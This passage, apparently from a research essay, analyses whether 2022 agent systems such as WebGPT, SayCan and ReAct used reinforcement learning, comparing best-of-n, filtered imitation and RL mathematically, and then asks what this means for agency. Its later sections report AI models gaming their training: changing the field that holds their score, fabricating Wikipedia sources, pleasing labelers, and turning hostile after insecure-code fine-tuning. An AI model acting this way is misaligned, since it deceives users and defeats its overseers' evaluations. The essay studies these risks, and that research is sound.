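OpenAI disclosed in the footnote that the methods differed, so it is hard to accuse the company of lying, but the footnote is a much weaker defense against the charge that it misled people. In the main text, OpenAI described RLHF, called the results InstructGPT, and then wrote that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default. It also wrote that they had been in beta on the API for more than a year, although the earliest of them had learned only from demonstrations. "Slightly different" is also an odd way to describe replacing RL with supervised training, even if both methods used the same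 human feedback. A developer who only wanted useful outputs might not have cared about the difference, but it was the most important fact about the model for anyone studying the effects of RL.

### Reinforcement learning at second hand

Some of FeedME's training text came from other models, and the index did not show how OpenAI had trained those. In a comment under janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader reported asking Jan Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, which models had written the top-rated samples. Leike answered "a mix of previously trained models" and said that few if any samples came from base models. The reader pointed out that this could mean models trained with RLHF, models trained only on demonstrations, earlier FeedME models, or something else.

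If RL-trained models wrote some of the samples, FeedME could have passed on habits that those models had learned from reward. Suppose a fifth of all the rated outputs came from PPO models, and labelers gave the top score to 30% of those but only 15% of the rest. The PPO outputs then make up

$$\frac{0.2\times0.30}{0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.15}=\frac{1}{3}$$

of the samples that FeedME keeps, because better outputs are more likely to survive the filter. Now suppose that the PPO models search 99% of the time when someone asks about last night's match, the other models search 20% of the time, and the labelers' ratings don't depend on this. A model that copies the mixture searches about 46% of the time. No RL algorithm has touched its weights, but more than half of its tendency to search comes from RL on other models. (All these numbers are invented.)

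There is some evidence that this happened. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of the outputs their contractors compared came from supervised models and some came from PPO models. They also had labelers rate overall quality from 1 to 7, the same scale that FeedME used. In its January footnote, OpenAI wrote that the models on the API were trained on the same human feedback data as those in the paper. If the top-rated samples came from that collection, PPO models probably produced a minority of them. But text-davinci-002 had a newer base model, and OpenAI may have collected new samples for it, so we don't know whether RL indirectly influenced it.

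Gato, DeepMind's 2022 general-purpose agent, is a clearer case. Yao and colleagues mention it among agents inspired by progress in language models. Its builders trained it by supervised learning, but on data that included the behavior of agents trained with RL. Although no RL algorithm set Gato's weights, calling it an example of learning without RL would be misleading because some of its skills came from those agents.

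As far as OpenAI has disclosed, text-davinci-002 satisfies the reading that excludes RL from a model's history. RL-trained models may have written part of its training data, but that reading covers only the model's own weights. A stricter reading could also exclude this second-hand RL, but it would be very hard to apply, because builders would need to know the source of every text a model had learned from, including any text by other models in its pretraining data.

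The tabletop version of SayCan, which used text-davinci-002 to score skills, raises the same issue. No other part of it learned by RL, so any RL in the system would have to come from the language model's own training. The label "InstructGPT" in its code doesn't show that the model had been trained with PPO. But the tabletop version does fail the strictest reading of "no reinforcement learning on the language model", because its language model learned from text that had been filtered using human ratings.

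### Why ReAct did better on text-davinci-002

Yao and colleagues ran two of their ReAct experiments again with text-davinci-002, which they called GPT-3. It did better than PaLM-540B on both.

| Test | PaLM-540B | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 500 questions | 29.4% | 30.8% |
| ALFWorld, 134 games | 70.9% | 78.4% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that this was "possibly because" the GPT-3 model had been fine-tuned to follow human instructions, which is a sensible guess and presented as one. The fine-tuning was FeedME, a supervised method, so if they are right, supervised training made the model a better agent. Readers who took text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model could easily have concluded that RL had done so.

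The results are less clear than they look in the table. On HotpotQA, the two models differ by seven questions. PaLM had scored 27.4% with the same method in the main experiment, so the choice of questions moved its score by more than the gap between the two models. On ALFWorld, text-davinci-002 won 105 games and PaLM won 95. If we treat these as separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

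The choice of prompt, however, worked against text-davinci-002 in ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues used the set of examples that had worked best for PaLM, and text-davinci-002 still won more games. This makes a real advantage more likely than the win counts alone would suggest, though examples that help one model may well help another.

If the advantage is real, instruction tuning is only one possible cause. PaLM and text-davinci-002 came from different companies and differed in pretraining data and probably size. The training data for the base of text-davinci-002 also included a great deal of source code, which may help a model keep to a strict format of commands such as "search[Colorado orogeny]". Yao and colleagues changed all of these at once when they switched models.

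A fairer test of their explanation would be to run the same prompts on text-davinci-002 and its base, code-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues compared the two models on other language tasks, and the results showed little benefit from instruction tuning. In one task, the models read sentences from laptop reviews and judged the writer's opinion of a particular feature.

| Model | Training after the base | No examples | Three examples |
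|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | None | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 83.8% | 85.9% |

The base model, code-davinci-002, did best, and its lead over text-davinci-002 grew when the prompt contained examples. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples, but the small sample can't explain a gap of more than 11 points. Text-davinci-002 beat the base model at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and at working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other kinds of task it was about as good or worse, especially when the prompt contained examples.

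ReAct prompts also contain examples, so a base model might have done well with them too. The evidence from judging reviews is indirect, because that task takes one step and playing ALFWorld takes dozens. But it still means we shouldn't assume instruction tuning made text-davinci-002 better at ReAct.

### Agents on text-davinci-003

The papers on WebGPT, SayCan, MRKL and ReAct all came out before text-davinci-003, the first of OpenAI's largest public text models to be trained with PPO. In *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale, which had supplied the human feedback, calls it a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002.

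LangChain switched its default model to text-davinci-003 on the day the model was released, so agents that relied on the updated library's default began to run on an RLHF model. This is the clearest case from 2022 of prompted agents whose language model had been trained with RL. Two agents built with the same library could now differ in whether their model had been trained with RL, though neither developer had trained anything.

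The switch may have mattered more for some prompts than for others. Scale had both models sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 was with examples. Scale had an interest in the new model's success, but it published the unfavorable result too.

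If Scale's result carries over from sorting reviews to choosing tools, PPO would have helped LangChain's MRKL agent more than a ReAct agent, because the MRKL prompt contained no examples. Nobody had rewarded text-davinci-003 for using LangChain's tools, but general RL may have made it better at using them.

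## Where supervised learning shades into reinforcement learning

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, an RL algorithm. Several other systems are harder to classify because they used scores without an RL algorithm. WebGPT's best system generated 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score. SayCan's arm policy, the fine-tuned versions of ReAct, and OpenAI's FeedME models learned by filtered imitation, which is supervised training on outputs that have passed some test. Like RL, both methods make high-scoring outputs more common. If all three lead to the same behavior, "no RL" may describe the procedure but give little information about the result.

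### How far best-of-n moves a model

Give every output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the starting model's outputs that the reward model scores lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of $n$ independent draws lands at rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by that factor. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected outputs gives the formula in OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law for the KL divergence from the starting model:

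$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=64$ this is $4.16-0.98$, or about 3.17 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that the model never produces the same output twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The better output has a probability of one half, so no number of draws can move the model by more than $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overestimates the divergence for the match question from the opening example. Taking the best of 16 attempts raises the share of searches from 20% to 97%. The divergence in that choice is 1.44 nats, but the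 formula gives 1.84.

For long outputs, the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely single output. A WebGPT episode is long, with a series of commands and a paragraph of text. If no single episode has a probability above one in a million, the error for 64 attempts is below 0.01 nats.

### 3.17 nats against 12

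WebGPT's RL run ended 12 nats from the cloned model, while best-of-64 selection ended 3.17 nats from it. Both figures are measured over complete episodes, so they are comparable as distances. RL therefore changed the distribution of episodes more than selection did, but this does not show that it optimized the answers harder.

A policy can diverge a long way from the original without getting better or worse. Suppose the cloned model writes "so" and "therefore" equally often, and the RL model always writes "so". Each occurrence adds $\ln 2$ to the divergence, so 17 of them in an episode would account for nearly all of the 12 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially. In their experiments, a reward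 model with 6 billion weights replaced human judges, and they trained smaller reward models on its judgments. RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the smaller reward model's score instead of by divergence, although RL reached a higher peak score from the large model.

The measured difference also depends on which outputs are averaged over. The figure of 3.17 nats is an average over the outputs that selection keeps, so it barely reflects how thoroughly selection removes the bad ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n-1-\ln n$ when averaging over the starting model's outputs, which is almost 59 nats for 64 attempts.

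Neither figure measures quality as people judge it. Beirami and colleagues show that the reward model ranks the best of $n$ outputs above a fresh single output at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 98.5% for $n=64$. WebGPT's labelers preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. Part of that gap comes from errors in the reward model and part from disagreement among the labelers.

The amount of human feedback also limits what extra divergence can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modeled the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. They proved that a policy's average gain in true reward can't exceed

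$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards, $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given question. WebGPT's reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons. Even if $p$ were 1, the second term would be only 10.4, so divergence beyond 10.4 nats could not raise the limit any further. The RL run went past that point and best-of-64 stayed far below it. Real answers are not independent draws from a bell curve, so this is a rough guide at most, but it fits the remark by Nakano and colleagues that RL could easily overoptimize their reward model.

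### The policy that penalized RL aims for

With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting, RLHF has an ideal result with a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues also give:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reason is that, for any policy $\pi$, the quantity to maximize equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. In the match question, this formula gives the 99% and 45% chances of searching for $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$.

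PPO moves toward this policy by changing the model's weights, but a filter can reach it while leaving the weights fixed. The filter draws an output from the starting model and accepts it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, a rule that *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes as folklore. The accepted outputs then follow $\pi^*$ exactly. With $\beta=0.5$, the filter would accept every draw of "search" (expected reward 0.9) and 30% of the draws of "answer" (expected reward 0.3). About 45% of the accepted draws would be searches, which is also PPO's target. When $\beta$ is small, though, the filter rejects nearly every draw, so it becomes very slow.

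Best-of-n always returns something after a fixed number of draws. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues showed in *BOND* (2024) that it is also an exact optimum of penalized RL, but for a different reward. Apart from a small correction for repeated outputs, that reward is $\ln u$, where $u$ is the output's percentile rank as a fraction, and the penalty coefficient is $\beta=1/(n-1)$. With 64 draws, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as probable, and a middling answer practically disappears. No answer can become more than 64 times as probable as it was. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO also responds to how far ahead the best answer is.

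PPO and best-of-n generally aim for different policies, even when they use the same reward model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when the two coincide for a single continuous output. The rewards must have a maximum and thin out exponentially below it. For long texts, the two methods can come close under other conditions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved this for a model that picks every token independently and a reward that is the sum of per-token rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text.

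Both proofs let $n$ grow exponentially with the length of the text, and WebGPT's reward model scored each answer as a whole, so neither proof covers 64 attempts at a web search. Yang and colleagues have a more general result that does apply, which is that a method that earns nearly the best possible reward for its divergence must produce nearly the policy $\pi^*$. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which used up to 8,192 answers per prompt, best-of-n and a simulated version of $\pi^*$ improved in the same way as more comparison data was added. That simulation reweighted existing answers and trained no policy, so it is better evidence about the target of RL than about what PPO achieves.

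### Imitating what passed the test

Filtered imitation changes weights, which brings it closer to RL. Its very names leave its status unclear: it is "reinforced fine-tuning" in *Agent Q* (2024) and "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). Let $r(y)$ be 1 if an output passes the test and 0 if it fails. Training on the accepted samples moves the weights along

$$g_{\text{imitation}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{source}}}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\mid r(y)=1\right],$$

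where $\pi_{\text{source}}$ is whatever produced the samples. The policy gradient, which REINFORCE follows, is

$$g_{\text{RL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r(y)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\right]=P_\theta(r=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\mid r(y)=1\right].$$

If the samples come from the current policy, the two expressions differ only by the factor $P_\theta(r=1)$, the chance of passing, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. *Limite 1B* (2026) contains the same derivation for whole batches of questions.

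For example, a model might have three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, of which only A passes. The model gives each output a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Imitating A changes the three scores in the proportions $(+0.8,-0.5,-0.3)$. The policy gradient is $(+0.16,-0.10,-0.06)$, which is one fifth of that.

If training continues until nothing more can improve, both methods give A a probability of 1. The total shift is

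$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=1\times\ln\frac{1}{0.2}=\ln 5\approx1.61\text{ nats}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, penalized RL stops short of the filtered result and gives A a probability of 65%. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, its optimum approaches the filtered result. In general, filtering shifts a distribution by the logarithm of 1 over the acceptance rate. SayCan kept 12,000 of the robots' 276,000 attempts, or one in 23, which is a shift of about 3.14 nats, almost the same as best-of-64. However, the kept attempts made up only 15% of the arm policy's training data.

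### Where they part

Imitation and RL agree only for the first step. Suppose both A and C pass, and the accepted samples contain them in the ratio 40 to 60. The first step of either method shifts the model's ratio slightly further toward C. Imitation later corrects this because its data still contain 40% A. RL draws its next samples from the updated model, which produces C more often, so C's share keeps growing for as long as training continues. The reward doesn't correct this, because a model that always produces C also earns the full reward. This is one way RL can make a model's outputs less varied.

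Fresh samples can also help. If one output in a million is excellent, 3,000 recorded runs will almost certainly miss it, and training on them can't select it. An RL policy that gradually becomes more likely to try similar outputs may eventually find it. This matters more for acting systems than for single replies, because a policy that searches differently reaches pages the original policy never opened, which are missing from the recorded data.

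Keeping filtered imitation equivalent to RL takes a lot of sampling. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, had to collect new outputs after every update. ReAct, by contrast, trained for 4,000 steps on the same 3,000 runs. In *Aletheia*, filtered imitation also worked better when it departed from the policy gradient. Using every correct output scored 51.2, while using at most five per problem scored 67.2, because the limit kept easy problems from dominating the data.

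The two methods also treat failures differently, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. With five draws from the three-output model, there is a 33% chance that none is A. Filtered imitation then has nothing to learn from, and neither does REINFORCE without a baseline, since every reward is zero. With a baseline of 0.2, REINFORCE can still learn from the batch by lowering the probability of each failed output. Averaged over all possible batches, though, the baseline doesn't change the direction of training. On fixed data, pushing down failures can be harmful, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and training can keep reducing it forever. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats discarding the failures as a simple way to prevent this.

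Even on fixed data, filtered imitation has a mathematical connection to the RL objective. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out step by step, rests on the fact that $x\ge1+\ln x$ for any positive $x$. In the example where only A passes, the expected reward is simply $\pi(A)$, and the bound is

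$$\pi(A)\;\ge\;0.2\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{0.2}\right).$$

At the start both sides equal 0.2. When $\pi(A)$ reaches 1, the right side is only 0.52. The bound is therefore a good guide only near the policy that produced the data. This limitation seems to matter in practice. According to *Agent Q*, filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard RL at generating text, particularly on reasoning tasks.

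### The case for calling it reinforcement learning

The argument has three premises. The first is that RL is defined by its function, as any method that scores what a system does and uses the scores to make better-scored behavior more likely. The second is that a filter is a reward of 1 or 0, and a ranking is a reward with more values. The third is that filtering and selection make better-scored outputs more likely, and the mathematics above leaves little doubt about this.

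*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) supports the definition. It describes many RL algorithms as alternating between finding good data and imitating it. One simple way to find good data is to keep the 10% of attempts with the highest reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) similarly proves that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy gradient training amounts to repeatedly filtering the current policy's outputs and moving the policy toward what remains. A single round of filtered imitation would then be one round of RL.

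### The case against

Others reject the definition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, classifies methods by their learning objective, so fitting recorded actions "remains supervised learning even when the policy collected them". Filtered imitation uses the reward to select examples before training begins, and the training step only copies those examples.

They can also object that the mathematical equivalence covers too much. *GFT* (2026) shows that ordinary imitation of an expert is a policy gradient too, with a reward of 1 if the model's output exactly matches the expert's and 0 otherwise, and a weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ on each sample. If being expressible as a policy gradient were enough, WebGPT's training on human demonstrations and pretraining would both be RL, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

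Supporters can fairly reply that the reward in *GFT* measures only resemblance to an example, whereas a filter selects attempts by how well they turned out. That difference is real and is why there is a separate reading that excludes all reward signals, but it doesn't establish that a filter is RL.

RL does not always need fresh data. Q-learning, the family of methods behind SayCan's value network, can learn from recorded attempts, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, and researchers still call it RL. Its learning rule uses rewards directly, so it can recognize a good action even in an attempt that failed. A reasonable test is therefore whether the learning rule uses rewards, or whether the system repeatedly scores and learns from its own new behavior. A single round of filtered imitation meets neither condition. Many rounds would meet the second, and the supervised loss function would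 then be a poor reason to deny that the method was RL.

### Four cases

The table uses both definitions of RL. The third column shows the reading that fails under the narrower one, and the last column shows the additional readings that would fail if any use of scores counted as RL.

| Case | What the scores changed | Fails either way | Also fails under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's best-of-64 | Which finished answer the user receives | No reward signal | No RL anywhere |
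| SayCan's filtered episodes | Weights of the arm policy | No reward signal | No RL anywhere |
| ReAct's correct trajectories | Weights of the language model, for acting | No reward signal | The other three |
| FeedME | Weights of the language model, for following instructions | No reward signal | No RL in the model's history, no RL anywhere |

Best-of-64 is the weakest candidate for RL. No score carries over from one question to the next, so WebGPT chooses answers the same way after a thousand questions as it did on the first. Best-of-64 counts as RL only if searching through 64 answers counts as learning. Even then, the search changed no weights in the language model, so the two readings about the model itself would still hold.

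SayCan's arm policy learned from scored attempts, but earlier policies had made those attempts, so its training wasn't equivalent to a policy gradient even at the first step. Whether that training counts as RL hardly matters for SayCan as a whole. The value network was trained with RL, so "no RL anywhere" is already false of the system, and PaLM learned nothing from the filtered episodes.

The dispute matters most for the fine-tuned versions of ReAct, because their weights were updated using complete acting runs that had been judged correct. On the broad definition, these models had RL on the acting task. But PaLM-540B produced the runs, and the 8B and 62B models learned to imitate them without having their own attempts scored. Their training was therefore closer to learning from a teacher's successful runs. If the team had then collected the 62B model's correct runs, trained it on those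 and repeated the process several times, the broad definition would have been the better one. The dispute doesn't affect the prompted versions of ReAct, because their weights never changed.

FeedME used ratings of general replies, so "no RL for the acting task" is still true under either definition. It may have come closer to a repeated process than the other three cases, since earlier FeedME models may have written some of its samples. If OpenAI rated each model's outputs and trained the next model on the best ones, it was running a slow version of the loop that RL runs automatically. OpenAI's disclosures don't establish that it did this for text-davinci-002, which also had a new base model.

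## What the absence of reinforcement learning shows about agency

People have drawn opposite conclusions about agency from the acting systems of 2022. Some make what we can call the tool argument: nobody rewarded the language model for results, so it has no goals of its own and the system built around it is only a tool. Others make what we can call the loop argument: systems like ReAct pursued goals although nobody had trained their language models with RL, so agency doesn't require RL and comes from the loop of acting and observing.

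The debate is older than these systems. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, discusses a proposal to make AI safe by not letting it act. "Tool AIs" would only do things like classify and predict, and people would approve and carry out every action. Gwern argued that such tools would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than "Agent AIs", which act on their own and learn by RL.

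Gwern describes an agent as something that acts and has learned by RL. In 2016 these two properties usually came together, since the best-known AI systems that acted were game-playing programs that had learned from reward. ReAct on PaLM acted but had not learned by RL, so it isn't obvious which of Gwern's two categories it belongs to.

### Two senses of "agent"

A system is an agent in its behavior if it pursues a goal through feedback. It acts, observes the result, and chooses its next action in a way that makes the goal more likely. One way to measure this is to compare the system with a version that must fix all its actions in advance:

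$$A=P(\text{success}\mid\text{sees results})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{actions fixed in advance}).$$

Suppose a first search for last night's match finds the wrong match half the time, and a second search with the date added always finds the right one. A system that reads the results and searches again when necessary always succeeds, while one that must commit to a single search succeeds half the time, so $A$ is 0.5. The definition of $A$ does not depend on how the system acquired its skill.

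A system is an agent by origin if training rewarded it for the outcomes of its actions, and those rewards shaped what it tends to bring about. Because this definition depends on the system's history, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they are agents by origin.

| System | Pursues a goal through feedback | Shaped by reward for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary household thermostat | Yes, a very simple one | No |
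| ReAct with PaLM | Yes | No |
| GopherCite, RL version | Hardly, since it writes one answer | Yes |
| WebGPT, RL version | Yes | Yes |

The tool argument infers how a system behaves from how its model was trained. Its premises are that only reward for outcomes gives a model goals, and that nobody rewarded this model for outcomes. Even if both are true, they support only the conclusion that the model has no goals that came from reward. Concluding that the system is a tool requires a further premise, that a system can't pursue a goal unless its model has goals of its own. A thermostat is a counterexample, because it keeps a room at the temperature someone set even though nobody trained it.

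The loop argument uses "agency" in the behavioral sense throughout. If ReAct pursued goals through feedback and its model had never been through RL, then that one example is enough to show that RL isn't necessary for agency in that sense. It doesn't show that RL makes no difference to agency, because something can affect agency without being necessary for it.

### How well the 2022 systems pursued goals

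The loop argument depends on the system using feedback, and some of the 2022 systems hardly did. MRKL's published experiments end with one call to a calculator, and SayCan's language model received no feedback on whether a skill had worked.

ReAct is a better example, because PaLM could choose each search based on what the last one had returned. But it sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and when it repeated a failed action it was no longer using feedback. Later tests by Verma and colleagues on newer models suggest that the ability was also narrow, since it depended on prompt examples that closely matched the task. ReAct therefore supports the loop argument, but only for a weak and unreliable kind of agency.

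The tool argument is right about one thing, which is that the goal of each task was in the prompt. PaLM-540B used the same weights to choose steps for a kitchen robot, look up facts, play a household game and shop for furniture, while the prompt changed from task to task. None of these experiments revealed a standing goal of PaLM's own, if it had one.

Janus made a general case of this kind in *Simulators*, an essay published two months before the post about mode collapse. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its discussion of the essay, first describes three designs that early writers on AI safety had imagined. An agent pursues a built-in goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle only answers questions. Janus argued that a model like GPT fits none of these designs and is closer to a set of rules for continuing any situation that a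 text describes. The laws of physics apply equally to a person running for a bus and a rock rolling downhill, but the person's destination is not a goal of those laws. Similarly, a language model can produce the words of someone with a goal, and then of someone with the opposite goal, without either goal belonging to the model.

On this view, SayCan as a whole behaved like a genie and WebGPT like an oracle that used a browser, but the model inside each was something else. That fits the evidence from PaLM well, but it doesn't show that such systems are safe. If the prompt describes a harmful goal, a loop that is good at pursuing described goals will pursue it, and the harm doesn't depend on whether the goal is stored in the weights or in the prompt.

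The analogy also fits a base model, which has learned to continue all kinds of text, better than it fits WebGPT's cloned model. The cloned model had learned from thousands of demonstrations of answering questions with the browser, and it would have kept doing so with hardly any instructions. Cloning had trained part of the goal into the weights without any reward, so the prompt no longer had to supply that part.

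### Harmful behavior from supervised training

That already counts against the premise that only reward for outcomes can give a model goals. People who demonstrate a task are usually pursuing a goal, and a model that copies them well will do many of the things that serve it. Imitation doesn't obviously give a model tendencies that nobody demonstrated, though. A defender of the tool argument might rely on this, reasoning that if supervised training only reproduces its examples, builders can read the examples and know how the model will behave.

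Research on emergent misalignment has shown that this is wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did.

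A control experiment makes it unlikely that insecure code alone was responsible. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same kind of code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile. The most likely explanation is that the first model had learned how to write dangerous code and also something about the sort of assistant that would quietly give it to people.

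GPT-4o had been through RLHF before this experiment, so the earlier RL might have made it susceptible to the effect. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model from the Qwen family, which makes that explanation less plausible. However, their results are mostly about single answers, and giving a hostile answer is very different from carrying out a hostile plan over fifty steps. The results are strong evidence against inferring that a model is safe because it was trained without RL, but weaker evidence about agency.

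WebGPT is an earlier and milder example of the same problem. Labelers judged its answers by how well the references supported them. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. Their main evaluations used the system without an RL update, so the pressure to please labelers could affect those results only through selection by the reward model, the tuning of the cloned model and the demonstrators' habits. The team didn't separate these influences from one another or from what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining.

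### What reward can reinforce that nobody demonstrated

The WebGPT paper also warns about RL in particular. If the model could fill in forms on web pages, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Nakano and colleagues expected that RL would probably reinforce this behavior if the model were to "stumble across it", even if no human demonstrator had ever done it.

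Some invented numbers show why they single out RL. Suppose that the cloned model would edit Wikipedia in one episode out of 10,000, and that the false source raises the reward model's score by 0.2 points over other episodes. WebGPT's penalty for drifting was $\beta=0.02$. The ideal policy for penalized RL multiplies the odds of the better-scored behavior by

$$e^{0.2/0.02}=e^{10}\approx22{,}000,$$

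which takes the share of episodes with an edit from 0.01% to about 69%. A shift of that size needs 5.7 nats of divergence, less than half of what the real RL run covered. Choosing the best of 64 attempts can't do anything comparable. It returns an edited page only if at least one of the 64 attempts contains an edit, which happens for 0.64% of questions. Cloning gives no push in this direction at all if the demonstrations contain no edits.

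The absence of an RL update matters for safety here because it limits how common a rare trick can become, provided that nobody repeatedly retrains the model on its own best outputs. The size of the effect in my example depends on the 0.2-point advantage I chose, but best-of-64 sampling can make a trick at most 64 times as common, whatever the advantage.

The words "stumble across it" matter too. In 1,000 training episodes, a model that makes such an edit once in 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of doing it even once, and RL can't reinforce an action that never occurs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this a general form. They take any property of a model's outputs, such as agreeing with the user, and let $s$ be the amount of it in a given output. If $\omega$ is the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability, the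 average level of the property changes by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. If 1% of episodes contain an edit and one step triples their probability, the level rises by $0.01\times3-0.01$, or two percentage points. If no episode contains an edit, $s$ is always zero and so is the covariance.

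The formula doesn't include what the reward was for, so a property that merely accompanies high reward will also spread. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a toy model with 8,192 possible outputs, then trained a small Qwen model by RL on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then used 512 questions with wrong suggestions to test whether the model had become more or less inclined to follow them. Their formula closely matched the measured changes. RL can therefore change a tendency that its designers neither rewarded nor thought about, so a model "shaped by reward" doesn't necessarily have the goal that the reward expressed.

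IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios with weaknesses in the scoring. In each, models trained with standard RL learned to exploit the weakness without being told to cheat, for instance by changing the field that held their score instead of doing the task.

Nakano and colleagues nonetheless judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, for reasons that had little to do with the training method. The browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so WebGPT had no action for editing a page. They thought a sufficiently capable system might find a way around such limits, but that WebGPT was far from that capable. They also argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should grow with its abilities, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch early on any model that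 exploited its access. A builder who kept WebGPT's imitation and best-of-64 but added web forms and a much stronger model would lose both safeguards, the restricted actions and the limited capability, while still using no RL.

### What RL adds to a search agent

Gwern's essay predicted that agents trained by RL would outperform tools. This has proved right for search agents, though the systems without RL also behaved as agents. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) reports that RL raised the exact-match accuracy of search agents by as much as 32 percentage points.

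To find out which part of a search agent's work RL had improved, Selvendran divided the job into four roles: reasoning between steps, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and extracting the final answer. The models from before and after RL then shared these roles within a single run, using live search results. There are $2^4=16$ ways to divide four roles between two models. By comparing all 16, Selvendran could calculate each role's Shapley value, which is how much accuracy rises on average when the RL-trained model takes over that role.

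Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, more of the gain came from extracting the answer. In smaller base models, more of it came from reasoning and deciding when to search, which improved together. WebGPT had similarly reported that the answering phase explained more of the variation in scores than the browsing did.

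This partly supports the loop argument, because the models could already write usable queries before RL. But an increase of up to 32 points also means that RL can account for a good part of such an agent's success, even if a system may be an agent without it.

### Reward-seeking during OpenAI's o3 training

RL might also change what a model's behavior depends on, though it doesn't always produce a model that tries to get reward. One RL agent, rewarded for collecting a coin, learned instead to run to the right, where the coin usually was. But language models are trained on a lot of text about how companies train language models, so they can represent the process that scores their outputs and adjust to it.

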